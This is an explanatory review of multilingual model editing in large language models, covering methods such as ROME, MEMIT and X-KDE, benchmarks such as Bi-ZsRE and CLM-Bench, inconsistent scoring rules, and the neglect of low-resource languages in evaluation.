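# Multilingual model editing: which languages have been studied and which have been neglected

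## What it means to edit a fact in a multilingual model

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. During training it also learns facts, such as the capital of a country or the employer of a scientist, and stores them in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some of these facts are wrong from the start and others go out of date, but retraining a whole model to correct one fact is far too expensive. Model editing, which many papers call knowledge editing, changes a trained model's output about a chosen fact without retraining it. Research on multilingual model editing also examines whether changing a fact in one language changes it in others.

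On the poster for their survey of this field, *Editing Across Languages* (Durrani, Mousi and Dalvi, 2025), Durrani and colleagues used the example of the city that hosts EMNLP, a yearly conference on language technology. The model's original answer is Miami, and the edit should change it to Suzhou, in China. Suppose an editor makes this edit in English, then asks in English, Spanish, Arabic and Chinese where EMNLP takes place this year. If the edit has worked in every language, the answers are Suzhou, Suzhou, سوتشو and 苏州. If the transfer has failed, the English answer is Suzhou but the Arabic and Chinese ones are still Miami. A model may also reply to the Arabic question in English, an error that researchers call language confusion. As a side effect, the edit may also change the model's answer to Suzhou for ACL, a sister conference that meets elsewhere.

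Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) observed side effects of this kind in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They edited the model GPT-2 XL to give medicine as the physicist Pierre Curie's field. With two of the editing methods they tried, the model also gave medicine as the field of Robert Millikan, an unrelated physicist.

### Edit language, test language and four measures

The edit language is the language in which the model receives the new fact, here English, and the test language is the language in which the edited model is then questioned. *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) defines the goal formally. Let p be the model before the edit, p′ the model after it, and y the new answer. For any question x in test language t that means the same as the edited question, p′(x) should equal Iₜ(y), where Iₜ stands for translation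 into t. For every other question, p′(x) should equal p(x). Four measures assess how closely a method meets this goal.

| Measure | What it checks | Sample question after the edit | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | the edited question itself | Where does EMNLP take place this year? | Suzhou |
| Generality | the same question, reworded | Which city hosts EMNLP this year? | Suzhou |
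| Locality | an unrelated question | Where does ACL take place this year? | the same as before the edit |
| Portability | a consequence of the new fact | In which country does EMNLP take place this year? | China |

Each of the four measures can be applied in any test language, but papers differ in which languages they use. Wang and colleagues measure reliability only in the edit language and the other three in both the edit language and the test language, while other papers report reliability separately for every test language. Papers also use different names for the measures. Reliability is also called "efficacy", generality "paraphrase score", and locality "specificity" or "neighborhood score". Portability is the most loosely defined of the four, and Durrani and colleagues even use it for the transfer of an edit to a different version of the model.

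### Four families of methods

The survey sorts the methods by where the new fact is stored. The first family computes a change to a few chosen weights. These methods are quick and their effects stay fairly local, but an edit can transfer to another language only if the model represents the fact similarly in both languages.

A second family of methods leaves the model's weights unchanged. In-context editing writes the new fact into the prompt ahead of the question, and IKE, a well-known version, adds a few worked examples. SERAC instead stores the edits outside the model and uses a classifier to decide whether an incoming question concerns one of them. Such edits are easy to withdraw. Prompt-based edits take up space in the prompt, though, and they take up the most in languages whose words the model's tokenizer (the program that cuts text into units) splits into many pieces.

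Fine-tuning, the third family, continues training on the new fact, across either the whole network or selected parts. The edit usually succeeds, but the training often damages much else in the model. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the model GPT-J on false facts, it learned all of them but then got nearly 90% of the questions about neighbouring subjects wrong.

The last family trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, to produce the change. MEND, for instance, takes the adjustment that fine-tuning would make and transforms it into a more targeted one. How well this works depends heavily on the hypernetwork's training examples, so there is little reason to expect one trained on English edits to work well in Hindi.

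### How ROME rewrites one fact

Much of the multilingual literature tests or extends ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. ROME is one of the locate-then-edit methods, a group within the first family.

A typical language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. To find which internal states matter for recalling facts, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They then added noise to the subject, which made "Seattle" less likely. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its clean value, and measured how much the probability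 of the right answer recovered. Across 1,000 facts, restoring states in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name had a strong effect, and the MLPs accounted for most of it.

ROME treats an MLP as a store of keys and values. The first half of the MLP turns the subject's vector into a key, k. The second half multiplies the key by a weight matrix, W, to produce the value, Wk, a vector that encodes what the model will output about the subject. To change a fact, ROME changes W so that the same key yields a different value.

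1. Find the key. Run the model on several short texts that end in the subject ("EMNLP"), read off the vector that enters the second half of the MLP, and average. This gives k.
2. Find the desired value, v. Search by gradient descent for the vector that, put in place of the MLP's normal output, makes the model answer "Suzhou". A penalty keeps its continuations of "EMNLP is a" close to what they were, so that EMNLP remains a conference. No weights move yet.
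3. Take the difference between what W should return and what it returns now: r = v − Wk. This is the residual.
4. Add to W the matrix

ΔW = r·kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here kᵀ is the key written as a row. C is the average of kkᵀ over the keys produced by a large sample of Wikipedia text, so it reflects which directions keys commonly take, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. The denominator is a single number, and the numerator is a column times a row. Such a product is called a rank-one matrix, which is where the name comes from.

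Multiplying the new matrix by k cancels the fraction and leaves Wk + r, which is the intended output v. For any other key k′, the edit adds r scaled by kᵀC⁻¹k′ / (kᵀC⁻¹k) to the MLP's output. When this number is close to zero, the output hardly changes, and C⁻¹ keeps the total change across existing keys as small as possible. An Arabic question about EMNLP produces its own key, so the English edit changes the output for it only in proportion to this number. Since k and r both come from the English prompt, nothing in the formula ensures that the edit carries over to Arabic, and edits do transfer poorly to distant languages.

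*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), which writes the update in this form, cautions that the layer ROME edits need not be the layer where the model stores the fact. ROME also edits only one fact at a time, and in one direction. For example, teaching a model that the Space Needle is Seattle's landmark does not teach it that Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle.

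*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, which solves for thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) projects the change onto the null space of a sample of existing keys, meaning the directions in which changing the weight matrix W leaves the output for those keys unchanged. This matters most in sequential editing, where edits accumulate in the same model. After 2,000 sequential edits that inserted false facts into LLaMA3 (8B), the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit and 65.65% with MEMIT.

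The protection has limits. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reproduced the main editing scores and found that performance was stable up to 3,000 edits but declined after about 5,000. AlphaEdit's advantage was also uneven on newer models such as Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2. The guarantee covers only the sampled keys, so whether it protects what a model says in Hindi depends on whether the sample represents Hindi.

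### The English test sets behind the multilingual ones

Most multilingual test sets derive from one of three English ones. The oldest is zsRE. *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for extracting relations between things from text, with questions written by crowd workers. Editing researchers adapted it so that each item has a question with its answer, a rewording of the question, and an unrelated question to test locality. Several multilingual studies reuse a test set of 1,037 items that adds a portability question to each.

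CounterFact, the dataset Meng and colleagues made for ROME, has 21,919 records. Its new facts are deliberately false because a model might already have partly learned a true one, whereas a false one starts out unlikely. Its locality questions are also harder, because they concern close neighbours of the edited subject. For example, if an edit makes Michael Jordan a baseball player, the test checks whether the model still outputs basketball as Kobe Bryant's sport.

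*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether an edited model can answer questions that depend on the new fact. For example, after an edit that makes Rishi Sunak the British Prime Minister in place of Boris Johnson, the model must say who is married to the Prime Minister. That question takes two steps, and some in the set take four. The set contains 9,218 items with invented changes and 1,868 with real ones, found by comparing the database Wikidata in April 2021 and April 2023. GPT-J edited with ROME reproduced 88.3% of the new facts when asked directly, but answered only 7.4% of the multi-step questions, compared with 40.5% before any edit. A high reliability score is therefore weak evidence that a model can use a new fact.

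All three sets reflect choices made in English. Zhong and colleagues, for example, kept only facts that GPT-J could already recall when prompted in English. A translated test set contains the same selection of facts, but a model may never have learned some of them in Swahili.

### Why scores from different papers do not compare

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an edit that should change Watts Humphrey's employer from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. If the edit fails and the model still says "Illinois Institute of Technology", the answer scores zero on exact match, which requires the whole answer to be correct. With each word counted as a token, it scores 75% on F1, a measure of token overlap, because three of the four words match.

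A third rule, teacher forcing, can be just as lenient. The scorer supplies the correct earlier words and checks the model's next one, so a model given "Massachusetts" gets credit for continuing with "Institute of Technology". The fourth common rule requires only that the new answer now be more likely than the old one. This edit would fail that test, but a model that actually replied "Stanford" could pass if it now ranked Massachusetts above Illinois.

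Multilingual papers use all of these measures. *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (Ifergan and colleagues, 2024) scores by exact match. *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2026) counts the tokens the model predicts correctly when given the correct preceding tokens. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) requires the new answer to be the model's top choice. *DocTER* (2023) and Verma and colleagues compare the new answer with the old one.

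F1 and exact match can differ widely on the same outputs. Wang and colleagues report both. When they edited and tested one model in English with SERAC, reliability was 73.84 by F1 and 56.03 by exact match. When they edited the same model in English with ROME and asked reworded questions in Chinese, the scores were 26.65 and 6.75. Transfer to Chinese therefore looks weak by F1 and almost absent by exact match.

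*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaced the usual scoring with ordinary question answering. The edited model writes its own reply and stops on its own, and another language model judges the result. Average reliability on zsRE fell from about 96% to 43.8%. Teacher forcing and cutting the reply to the length of the right answer had inflated the usual scores the most.

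Some papers measure locality by comparing the edited model's answers with a reference answer, and others by comparing them with the unedited model's answers. Liu and colleagues found that LLaMA3 agreed with the reference answer on only about a third of zsRE's locality questions before any edit. A locality of 32% can therefore mean that nothing has changed if the paper uses reference answers, but it would mean serious damage if the paper uses the unedited model. Durrani and colleagues warn that exact comparison across papers is not always possible. It is safer to compare methods or languages within one paper, and to check the scoring rule before interpreting a score.

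### Low-resource languages, and why script is a separate matter

A low-resource language has little digital text or labelled data (text that people have annotated for some task). The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much a language has. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) compares two unnamed national languages, one with 29 million native speakers and two million Wikipedia articles, the other with 18 million native speakers and 5,500 articles. The paper sorts the world's languages into six classes, using Wikipedia pages to measure unlabelled text and two large catalogues to count labelled datasets.

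| Class | Data available | Example | Share of languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | virtually none | Dahalo | 88.17% |
| 1 | some text, almost no labelled data | Bhojpuri | 8.93% |
| 2 | a small set of labelled data | Zulu | 0.76% |
| 3 | a strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian | 1.13% |
| 4 | a great deal of text, less labelled data | Russian | 0.72% |
| 5 | plenty of both | English | 0.28% |

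Class 5 has seven languages. Amharic and Swahili, with 22 and 18 million speakers by the paper's count, are in class 2. Joshi and colleagues group classes 0 to 2 as languages with limited or no data. This is a workable definition of "low-resource", though editing papers often use the label more loosely.

The classes do not record script. Zulu, in class 2, uses the Latin alphabet, as English does, while Russian and Korean, in class 4, do not. Hindi and Urdu speakers can understand one another in everyday speech, but Hindi is written in Devanagari and Urdu in a form of the Arabic script, so a model receives the same name as two unrelated strings of tokens. Ifergan and colleagues found that edits transfer better between languages that share a script. A study that tests only Spanish, German and French cannot measure this effect, or that of resources, because the three languages do not differ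 in either. Adding Hindi changes script, resources and distance from English at once, so a drop in scores alone is not enough to tell which is responsible.

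## The 2025 survey of multilingual editing

Durrani and two colleagues at the Qatar Computing Research Institute posted a first version of *Editing Across Languages* in May 2025 and presented the paper at EMNLP in Suzhou that November. They call it the first comprehensive survey of methods and test sets for multilingual model editing. They ran no experiments, so their conclusions about how well edits transfer and which languages remain untested depend on what the original papers reported.

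### What the earlier surveys left out

Durrani and colleagues name three general surveys of model editing and write that none considers the specific problems of editing across languages. This is true of the earliest, *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023), which covers image classifiers, graph networks and a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions, but not editing in more than one language. It mentions machine translation only as a task on which researchers tested an editing method. None of its six proposals for future work concerns languages, though one concerns models that handle images and audio as well as text.

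The other two surveys mention multilingual editing briefly. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) lists 22 datasets, of which one, MLaKE, is multilingual. It describes MLaKE in a short paragraph, but its lists of challenges and future directions don't mention languages. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) has a few sentences on multilingual methods and test sets, but its experiments use a benchmark built from six other datasets.

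*Multilingual Large Language Model* (2024), a survey of models that work in many languages, also has a short section on editing. It describes two open problems: how to keep adding facts without losing old ones, and how to balance universal knowledge with knowledge specific to one language, such as its slang. Durrani and colleagues do not cite this survey, although they raise a similar point about culture. They compare editing methods and test sets across languages, which none of the four surveys did.

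### Ten test sets, and one that is missing

The survey's main benchmark table covers ten test sets. The last column here shows whether people wrote or checked the items, according to the survey.

| Test set | Languages | Origin | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMIKE-53 | 53 | zsRE, CounterFact and a third set, translated by GPT-4o | partial |
| MzsRE | 12 | zsRE, translated by Google Translate | no |
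| MKEB | 12 | Wikidata facts, with questions by ChatGPT and translation by Baidu | no |
| CroLin-MQuAKE | 7 | MQuAKE in translation | yes |
| MLaKE | 5 | Wikipedia facts, with questions by ChatGPT | yes |
| Bi-ZsRE | 2 | zsRE, translated into Chinese by GPT models | test items only |
| Eva-KELLM (now DocTER) | 2 | documents by ChatGPT, based on CounterFact | unclear |
| CounterFact in Catalan | 2 | CounterFact, translated by the Aina program | yes |
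| MQuAKE-AR | 1 | MQuAKE in Arabic | yes |
| CKnowEdit | 1 | errors of fact, language and logic in Chinese | yes |

The language counts are inconsistent about including English. The count of 53 for BMIKE-53 includes it, but the count of seven for CroLin-MQuAKE covers only the languages into which an English set was translated (German, Spanish, Chinese, Russian, Hindi, Bengali and Swahili). Including English would make eight.

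None of the three largest sets has been fully checked by humans. In an appendix, Durrani and colleagues report that MLaKE, CroLin-MQuAKE and MQuAKE-AR test single-step and multi-step questions but do not support the four standard measures. This leaves only CKnowEdit and the Catalan version of CounterFact with both fully checked items and all four measures, and together they cover Catalan, English and Chinese.

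The main table omits BabelEdits, a test set of 60 languages, so anyone who reads only that table would take BMIKE-53 for the largest test set. Durrani and colleagues knew of BabelEdits, since they cite it when discussing the danger that a few edits can damage a model's general performance. Their appendix also has a row labelled "BabelNet", with a tick in every column. This is probably a mislabelled entry for BabelEdits, which draws on BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary.

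### Which method gave the best balance

Durrani and colleagues rate 19 methods or groups of close variants on cross-lingual transfer, and none gets the top mark. Ten get the lowest, including ROME, MEMIT, SERAC and ordinary fine-tuning. The other nine, rated "partial", are in-context editing and eight methods designed for several languages.

The survey rates X-KDE best for its overall balance of reliability, generality and locality. X-KDE trains a model on parallel examples of edits in two languages. The survey also singles out LU-LAFNs for its locality. LU-LAFNs stores its changes outside the model and applies them only when a question mentions the edited subject.

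The evidence for this ranking is thin. The chart that compares the methods combines results from just two papers, each of which introduced one of the leading methods it tested (X-KDE and LU-LAFNs). Durrani and colleagues describe the combined scores as approximate and stress broad trends over exact ranks. The models were also small. Wu, Ding and colleagues, who introduced X-KDE in *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (2025), tested it on models of at most 7 billion parameters and note that models above 70 billion could give more robust results.

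Some of the table's ratings also conflict with the survey's text. LTE, a fine-tuning method trained on edits in a single language, gets the lowest mark for cross-lingual transfer, but the text describes its "strong cross-lingual generalization". In-context editing gets full marks for locality, but the text describes the locality of IKE, its best-known version, as relatively poor.

In a separate table, the survey rates hypernetworks as suitable for sequential editing. Mazzia and colleagues report the opposite for two of the three hypernetwork methods in the survey. KnowledgeEditor fails after a couple of successive edits, and MEND gradually loses its ability to edit. Both were trained to edit the original model, and each edit moves the model further from its original state.

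The individual ratings are therefore unreliable, but the broad pattern is more believable: methods designed for one language transfer poorly to others, and those designed for several do somewhat better.

### Which edits transfer

Durrani and colleagues find that the strongest predictor of transfer is how closely two languages are related. An English edit takes effect more often in Spanish or German than in Chinese or Arabic. One of their sources, *MLaKE* by Wei, Deng and colleagues, reports the same pattern across English, Chinese, Japanese, French and German. The survey suggests that a shared script adds only a marginal benefit, but these examples cannot settle that because script and language family change together in them.

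Durrani and colleagues also appear to misreport the evidence on script. They credit Beniwal and colleagues (2024) with showing that the difference between Devanagari and Tamil script reduces transfer, but that study covered English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Gujarati and Bengali, not Tamil. *Breaking Boundaries* (2024), which studied ROME and MEMIT in eight languages, does include Tamil, but the survey does not cite it.

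Edits made in English generally transfer better than edits made in Arabic or Chinese. Durrani and colleagues think the likely cause is that English and other high-resource languages dominate training. The Arabic evidence comes from a separate study by the same three researchers, and the Chinese evidence comes from four papers by others.

But Arabic and Chinese are weak examples of low-resource languages. Joshi and colleagues put both in class 5, the same class as English, so we can learn little from the results about edits made in Swahili. The results do show an advantage for English, which could come from its share of the training text, its script, or test questions that were first written in English.

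Transfer weakens further when a question requires several steps, but larger and more capable models give better results. Part of the evidence for this is a comparison of LLaMA-3.1-8B with Qwen2-7B and Bloomz-7B, which differ much more in design and training than in size. A chart of generality within two model families is better evidence on size, and scores rise with size in both. One line shows the retrieval method ReMaKE averaged over ten languages and the other shows in-context editing averaged over 53, so the chart shows how scores change with size but can't be used to compare the two methods.

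The gap between methods is also smaller with stronger models. LU-LAFNs beat a multilingual version of MEMIT by more than 25 points on Bloomz-7B, but by less than 10 on LLaMA-3.1-8B.

### What "largely absent" can mean

Durrani and colleagues write that most studies evaluate only high-resource languages, and that systematic evaluation on low-resource, morphologically complex and under-represented languages "remains largely absent". Their examples are Swahili and Urdu. (Urdu is in class 3 of the grading by Joshi and colleagues, so it counts as low-resource only in a looser sense.)

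The survey's own list of test sets seems to contradict this. CroLin-MQuAKE includes Swahili, and BMIKE-53 covers 53 languages. Durrani and colleagues report that in-context editing transfers reasonably well across those 53. But the statement makes sense if it concerns results rather than test items. Swahili questions existed in 2025, but they provide no evidence until someone tests an edited model on them and publishes the Swahili scores.

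Few researchers could have done so. According to the survey, BMIKE-53, CroLin-MQuAKE and MKEB were not public in mid-May 2025. Of the other datasets in the main table, MzsRE covers the most languages, with twelve, and none of them is in classes 0 to 2.

The 53-language results also come only from in-context editing, so they do not show whether ROME or X-KDE would work in Urdu. The survey's chart reduces all 53 languages to one average per model, and a decent average can hide near-total failure in a few of them. A systematic evaluation would need several kinds of editing method, edits in low-resource languages as well as English, and separate scores for each language.

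Translation quality is a further problem. BMIKE-53 inspected some translations by hand, and also translated samples back and measured their overlap with the original text using the BLEU score. An unnatural translation can still score well if translating it back recovers the original words. A wrong answer may then be due to a badly worded question, especially in languages that translation systems handle poorly.

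Durrani and colleagues also object that most test sets treat facts as the same in every language. A translated question about a British prime minister works in Swahili, but a set made only of such questions omits local knowledge that has no direct English equivalent. They consider this gap especially important for low-resource languages.

"Largely absent" was slightly too strong even as a statement about results, since *Breaking Boundaries* had already tested weight edits in Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. Durrani and colleagues do warn in the survey that they may have missed recent or niche work.

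### Surveys and experiments since then

*A Survey on Multilingual Large Language Models* (Frontiers Journals, 2026), a later general survey by a team led by Xu Yue-Mei of Beijing Foreign Studies University, groups these models' problems under corpora, alignment and bias. It adds context on the uneven text that models learn from, but editing is not one of its three main topics.

In November 2026, Verma and colleagues tested Hindi and also Urdu, one of the two languages that Durrani and colleagues named. Other recent work has stayed with better-resourced languages. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* covers six languages and calls for benchmarks that cover hundreds. *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (May 2026) reuses the twelve languages of MzsRE, with 700 test items. *CLM-Bench*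 (2026), which cites the survey, avoids translation errors by starting from facts native to Chinese, but it covers only Chinese and English.

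## English and Chinese, the most studied pair

Of the ten test sets in the main table of the survey by Durrani and colleagues, at least six include Chinese, and two of those cover only English and Chinese. This is largely because of who does the research. Teams at Chinese universities and companies built both of the two-language sets, and later the editing method X-KDE and the test set CLM-Bench. The pair is also useful for testing because the two languages are unrelated and share no script, but both have plenty of text. If an edit to a model trained on both fails to carry over from one language to the other, a lack of data is unlikely to be the reason.

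### Bi-ZsRE and the first scores in both directions

Before 2023, researchers usually edited a large language model and questioned it in the same language. In a paper posted in 2023 and presented at the ACL conference in 2024, Wang and colleagues measured how an English edit affects a model's Chinese answers, and vice versa. They needed the same questions in both languages, so they translated part of the zsRE dataset into Chinese and called the result Bi-ZsRE.

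OpenAI's GPT-3.5 translated 10,000 training items and 3,000 validation items, a random sample chosen to keep costs down. The stronger GPT-4 translated all 1,037 test items. Three native Chinese speakers then checked the test translations and changed about 6% of the items.

The team ran seven editing methods: fine-tuning, SERAC, IKE, MEND, ROME, MEMIT and KN, which looks for the individual neurons that hold a fact and changes them. They used four models with about 7 billion parameters each, two of them versions of LLaMA with extra Chinese training and two of them Chinese-English models from the company Baichuan. The scores below are the percentage of reworded questions that one of the LLaMA versions, Chinese-LLaMA-Plus-7B, answered exactly right after editing.

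| Method | English edit, English question | English edit, Chinese question | Chinese edit, Chinese question | Chinese edit, English question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 87.85 | 6.75 | 39.92 | 8.87 |
| MEMIT | 81.97 | 6.75 | 39.34 | 8.97 |
| SERAC | 27.10 | 0.29 | 37.32 | 0.00 |
| IKE | 98.36 | 69.72 | 95.37 | 77.24 |

The table leaves out fine-tuning, MEND and KN because they scored under 3% even on the edited question, so there was hardly any edit to transfer. ROME and MEMIT did change the model, but whether the edit was made in English or Chinese, it mostly did not carry over to the other language. This was true even on Baichuan2-7B, the strongest of the four models in both languages, where MEMIT's Chinese edits scored 88.52 in Chinese and 1.35 in English.

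IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt, was the exception. On Baichuan2-7B, it scored about 70 on English questions and 96 on Chinese ones, whichever language the edit was in. But IKE also changed answers to unrelated questions. After English edits to Chinese-LLaMA-Plus-7B, its locality F1 on Chinese questions was 36.16, compared with 97.31 for MEMIT. None of the methods did well on portability questions, which test consequences of the new fact. After English edits with ROME, the same model got none of these exactly right in either language, and with IKE it got 17.84% right in English and 4.24% in Chinese.

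Wang and colleagues also concluded that English edits work better than Chinese ones, perhaps because the models know English better. But ROME's Chinese edits to Baichuan2-7B score 19.38 on reliability and 83.70 on generality, which would mean the model answers reworded questions correctly four times as often as the questions it was edited on. The reliability scores for Chinese edits are probably wrong. Generality is safer to compare, and by that measure ROME's Chinese edits did better than its English ones on Baichuan2-7B (83.70 against 59.88) but worse on Chinese-LLaMA-Plus-7B.

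### Editing from documents

Eva-KELLM, which appeared shortly before Bi-ZsRE, uses whole documents instead of single facts. *Trends in Integration of Knowledge and Large Language Models* (2023) lists its first version with 8,882 English and 6,930 Chinese items. The current version, *DocTER*, is smaller, with 3,000 English and 1,000 Chinese documents. ChatGPT wrote these documents as press releases about invented facts, such as Lyon being twinned with Manila, and people reviewed every one.

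MEMIT cannot take a whole document as input, so *DocTER* first used ChatGPT to extract the facts. After InternLM-7B was edited with facts from English documents, it gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 51.56% of Chinese questions. With Chinese documents and English questions, the figure was only 31.40%. Much of this gap arose before editing, because ChatGPT recovered 88.51% of the intended facts from the English documents but only 56.50% from the Chinese ones. When *DocTER* gave MEMIT the correct facts directly, the figures were 55.17% and 47.39%, which narrowed the gap from 20 percentage points to 8.

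### X-KDE: training a model to carry edits across

In *Edit Once, Update Everywhere*, Wu and colleagues instead use a method called X-KDE, which trains the model once to use new facts across languages. After that, each edit is only a sentence supplied with the question, and the weights no longer change.

The first of two training stages is instruction tuning, which means further training on examples of a task done correctly. Each example combines an edit in one language with a question in the same language or the other one. Suppose the edit, in English, is "The capital of Japan is Osaka". If the question, in Chinese, is what the capital of Japan is, the right output is 大阪 (Osaka). If the Chinese question is about Japan's political system, the edit is irrelevant and the right output describes a constitutional monarchy. Including unrelated questions like this helps preserve locality, meaning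 that an edit doesn't change answers it shouldn't affect. When Wu and colleagues left them out, locality on Chinese questions after English edits fell from 95.05 to 76.21.

After this stage the model may still answer a Chinese question in English, or merely spell out the sound of an English name in Chinese characters. The second stage, preference optimisation, works on these errors. The model writes several answers to one question, and a small translation model called NLLB scores each by how probable the correct Chinese answer would be as a translation of it. A high-scoring answer, w, and a low-scoring one, l, then form a training pair. If P(w) is the probability that the model gives to answer w, its odds are P(w) / (1 − P(w)). Let r be the odds of w divided by the odds of l. Training adds a weighted penalty to the one from the first stage:

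penalty = −log( r / (1 + r) )

When the model gives the two answers equal probability, r is 1 and the penalty is 0.69. When the better answer has nine times the odds of the other, the penalty falls to 0.11. Training therefore pushes the model towards answers that are right in the test language.

The next table gives the results for LLaMA2-Chat-7B on Bi-ZsRE. The first two columns show reliability when the edit is in one language and the question is in the other. The averages cover all four measures in both test languages. LTE is the earlier method that trains on edits in a single language.

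| Method | English edit, Chinese question | Chinese edit, English question | Average, English edits | Average, Chinese edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 49.94 | 44.14 | 73.43 | 65.69 |
| IKE | 67.83 | 65.87 | 73.33 | 80.79 |
| LTE | 76.86 | 64.63 | 84.28 | 78.87 |
| X-KDE | 94.81 | 93.49 | 91.04 | 88.49 |

The averages make weak methods look better than they are, because a method that changes nothing still scores high on locality. Reliability scores also stay well above zero when a method has little effect. One version of fine-tuning barely worked, scoring 53.51 in English after English edits, yet it still scored 51.81 in Chinese. ROME's 49.94 is therefore probably close to what the model would have scored without editing. X-KDE scores far above that.

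Part of X-KDE's lead comes from its training improving the model's Chinese in general. LLaMA2-Chat-7B's score on a Chinese test of common-sense reasoning rose from 4.67 to 45.13 after the training. Some of the second stage's gain comes from formatting, such as writing a year as 2006年 instead of 2006. But these improvements can't explain the whole lead, because on Qwen2.5-7B, which already handles Chinese well, X-KDE still scored 90.42 on Chinese questions after English edits, against 73.95 for LTE.

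Most of the gain depends on parallel data. With only the first stage, the average for English edits was already 88.05. Without the examples that mix the two languages, reliability on Chinese questions dropped from 94.81 to 76.86, the same as LTE's. To make these examples, Wu and colleagues started from six English datasets, including zsRE, CounterFact and MQuAKE, and had DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, write harder questions and answers, grade them and translate them into Chinese. The paper's text gives a total of 388,000 examples, but its table adds up to 288,000, half in each language.

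Repeating this recipe for Zulu would take well over 100,000 machine-translated examples and a second translation model to rank the answers. The model being edited would also already have to write decent Zulu. Less may be enough, since the paper lists training data only in English and Chinese, yet after English edits X-KDE scored 89.66 in Thai, compared with 62.04 for LTE. But this is weak evidence for Zulu because Thai has a substantial web presence.

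### Facts that start in Chinese

Durrani and colleagues object that translated test sets omit local knowledge, and this is true of Bi-ZsRE. For example, the Chinese character 乐 is pronounced yuè in the word for music (音乐) and lè in the word for happy (快乐). A model that mixes these up has made a factual error, but a translated English test set would not contain the question because nobody would ask it in English. Other facts can be stated in English but are less likely to appear in an English test set, such as the fact that Lu Xun wrote the short story "Kong Yiji".

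*CKnowEdit* (2024) collects errors that models make in Chinese. Its material includes ancient poetry, proverbs, idioms, classical Chinese and pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese sounds in Latin letters. It is only in Chinese, so it can't measure whether edits transfer to other languages. A bilingual version might not be able to either, because a pinyin answer such as "yuè" has no translation.

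CLM-Bench, which Yucheng Hu and two colleagues at Tianjin University posted in January 2026, covers facts that can be stated in both languages. They used the model DeepSeek-R1 to write roughly 1,100 items in Chinese, each with an English version, across 24 subject areas. Human reviewers removed duplicates, checked that the original answers were true and the new ones clearly false, and corrected the English. This left 1,010 pairs. Chinese literature was the largest subject, with 10.1% of them.

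CLM-Bench is less natively Chinese than this suggests. The example in the instructions for DeepSeek-R1 changes the main economic form of medieval Europe from the manorial economy to industrial manufacturing. Hu and colleagues also chose subjects that are well represented in both languages, which favours the Chinese facts that English speakers are most likely to know. The locality questions still come from zsRE. The benchmark does avoid the awkward Chinese of questions machine-translated from English.

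### Edits that stay in one language

Transfer was still poor on CLM-Bench, which suggests that bad translation was not the main reason for the low scores on Bi-ZsRE. Hu and colleagues used MEMIT to make 1,000 edits at once in four models. Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B were trained mostly on English text, while the other two models' training data included a large share of Chinese. The scores are reliability percentages.

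| Model | Chinese edits, Chinese questions | Chinese edits, English questions | English edits, English questions | English edits, Chinese questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 63.21 | 19.55 | 75.47 | 44.42 |
| Qwen2-7B | 67.56 | 22.36 | 80.69 | 46.60 |
| Llama2-Chinese-7B | 13.23 | 30.27 | 71.42 | 39.79 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.99 | 27.35 | 57.74 | 33.85 |

The paper summarizes such results in a transfer score. For Llama3-8B, the score is 30.93% for Chinese edits and 58.86% for English edits. For Qwen2-7B, it is 33.10% for Chinese and 57.75% for English. English edits therefore seem to transfer almost twice as well as Chinese ones.

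MEMIT's cross-language scores on Llama3-8B, 44.42 in Chinese and 19.55 in English, probably do not show much real transfer in either direction. Hu and colleagues also ran PMET, another locate-then-edit method, on the same model, and it scored about 42 to 43 in Chinese and 19.5 in English regardless of the edit language. PMET seems to have changed almost nothing, so these are roughly the scores of an unedited model, and MEMIT's are nearly identical. The gap between MEMIT's two scores probably reflects a higher baseline on Chinese questions.

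The transfer score can also be misleading. The published values match the lower of the two languages' reliabilities divided by the higher, so a method that fails equally often in both languages still scores high. AlphaEdit's Chinese edits to Qwen2-7B, for example, scored 99.35% because reliability was about 17% in both Chinese and English.

Making 1,000 Chinese edits to Mistral-7B seriously damaged the model, but mostly in Chinese. Locality on unrelated questions was 12.18% in Chinese and 85.56% in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the damage.

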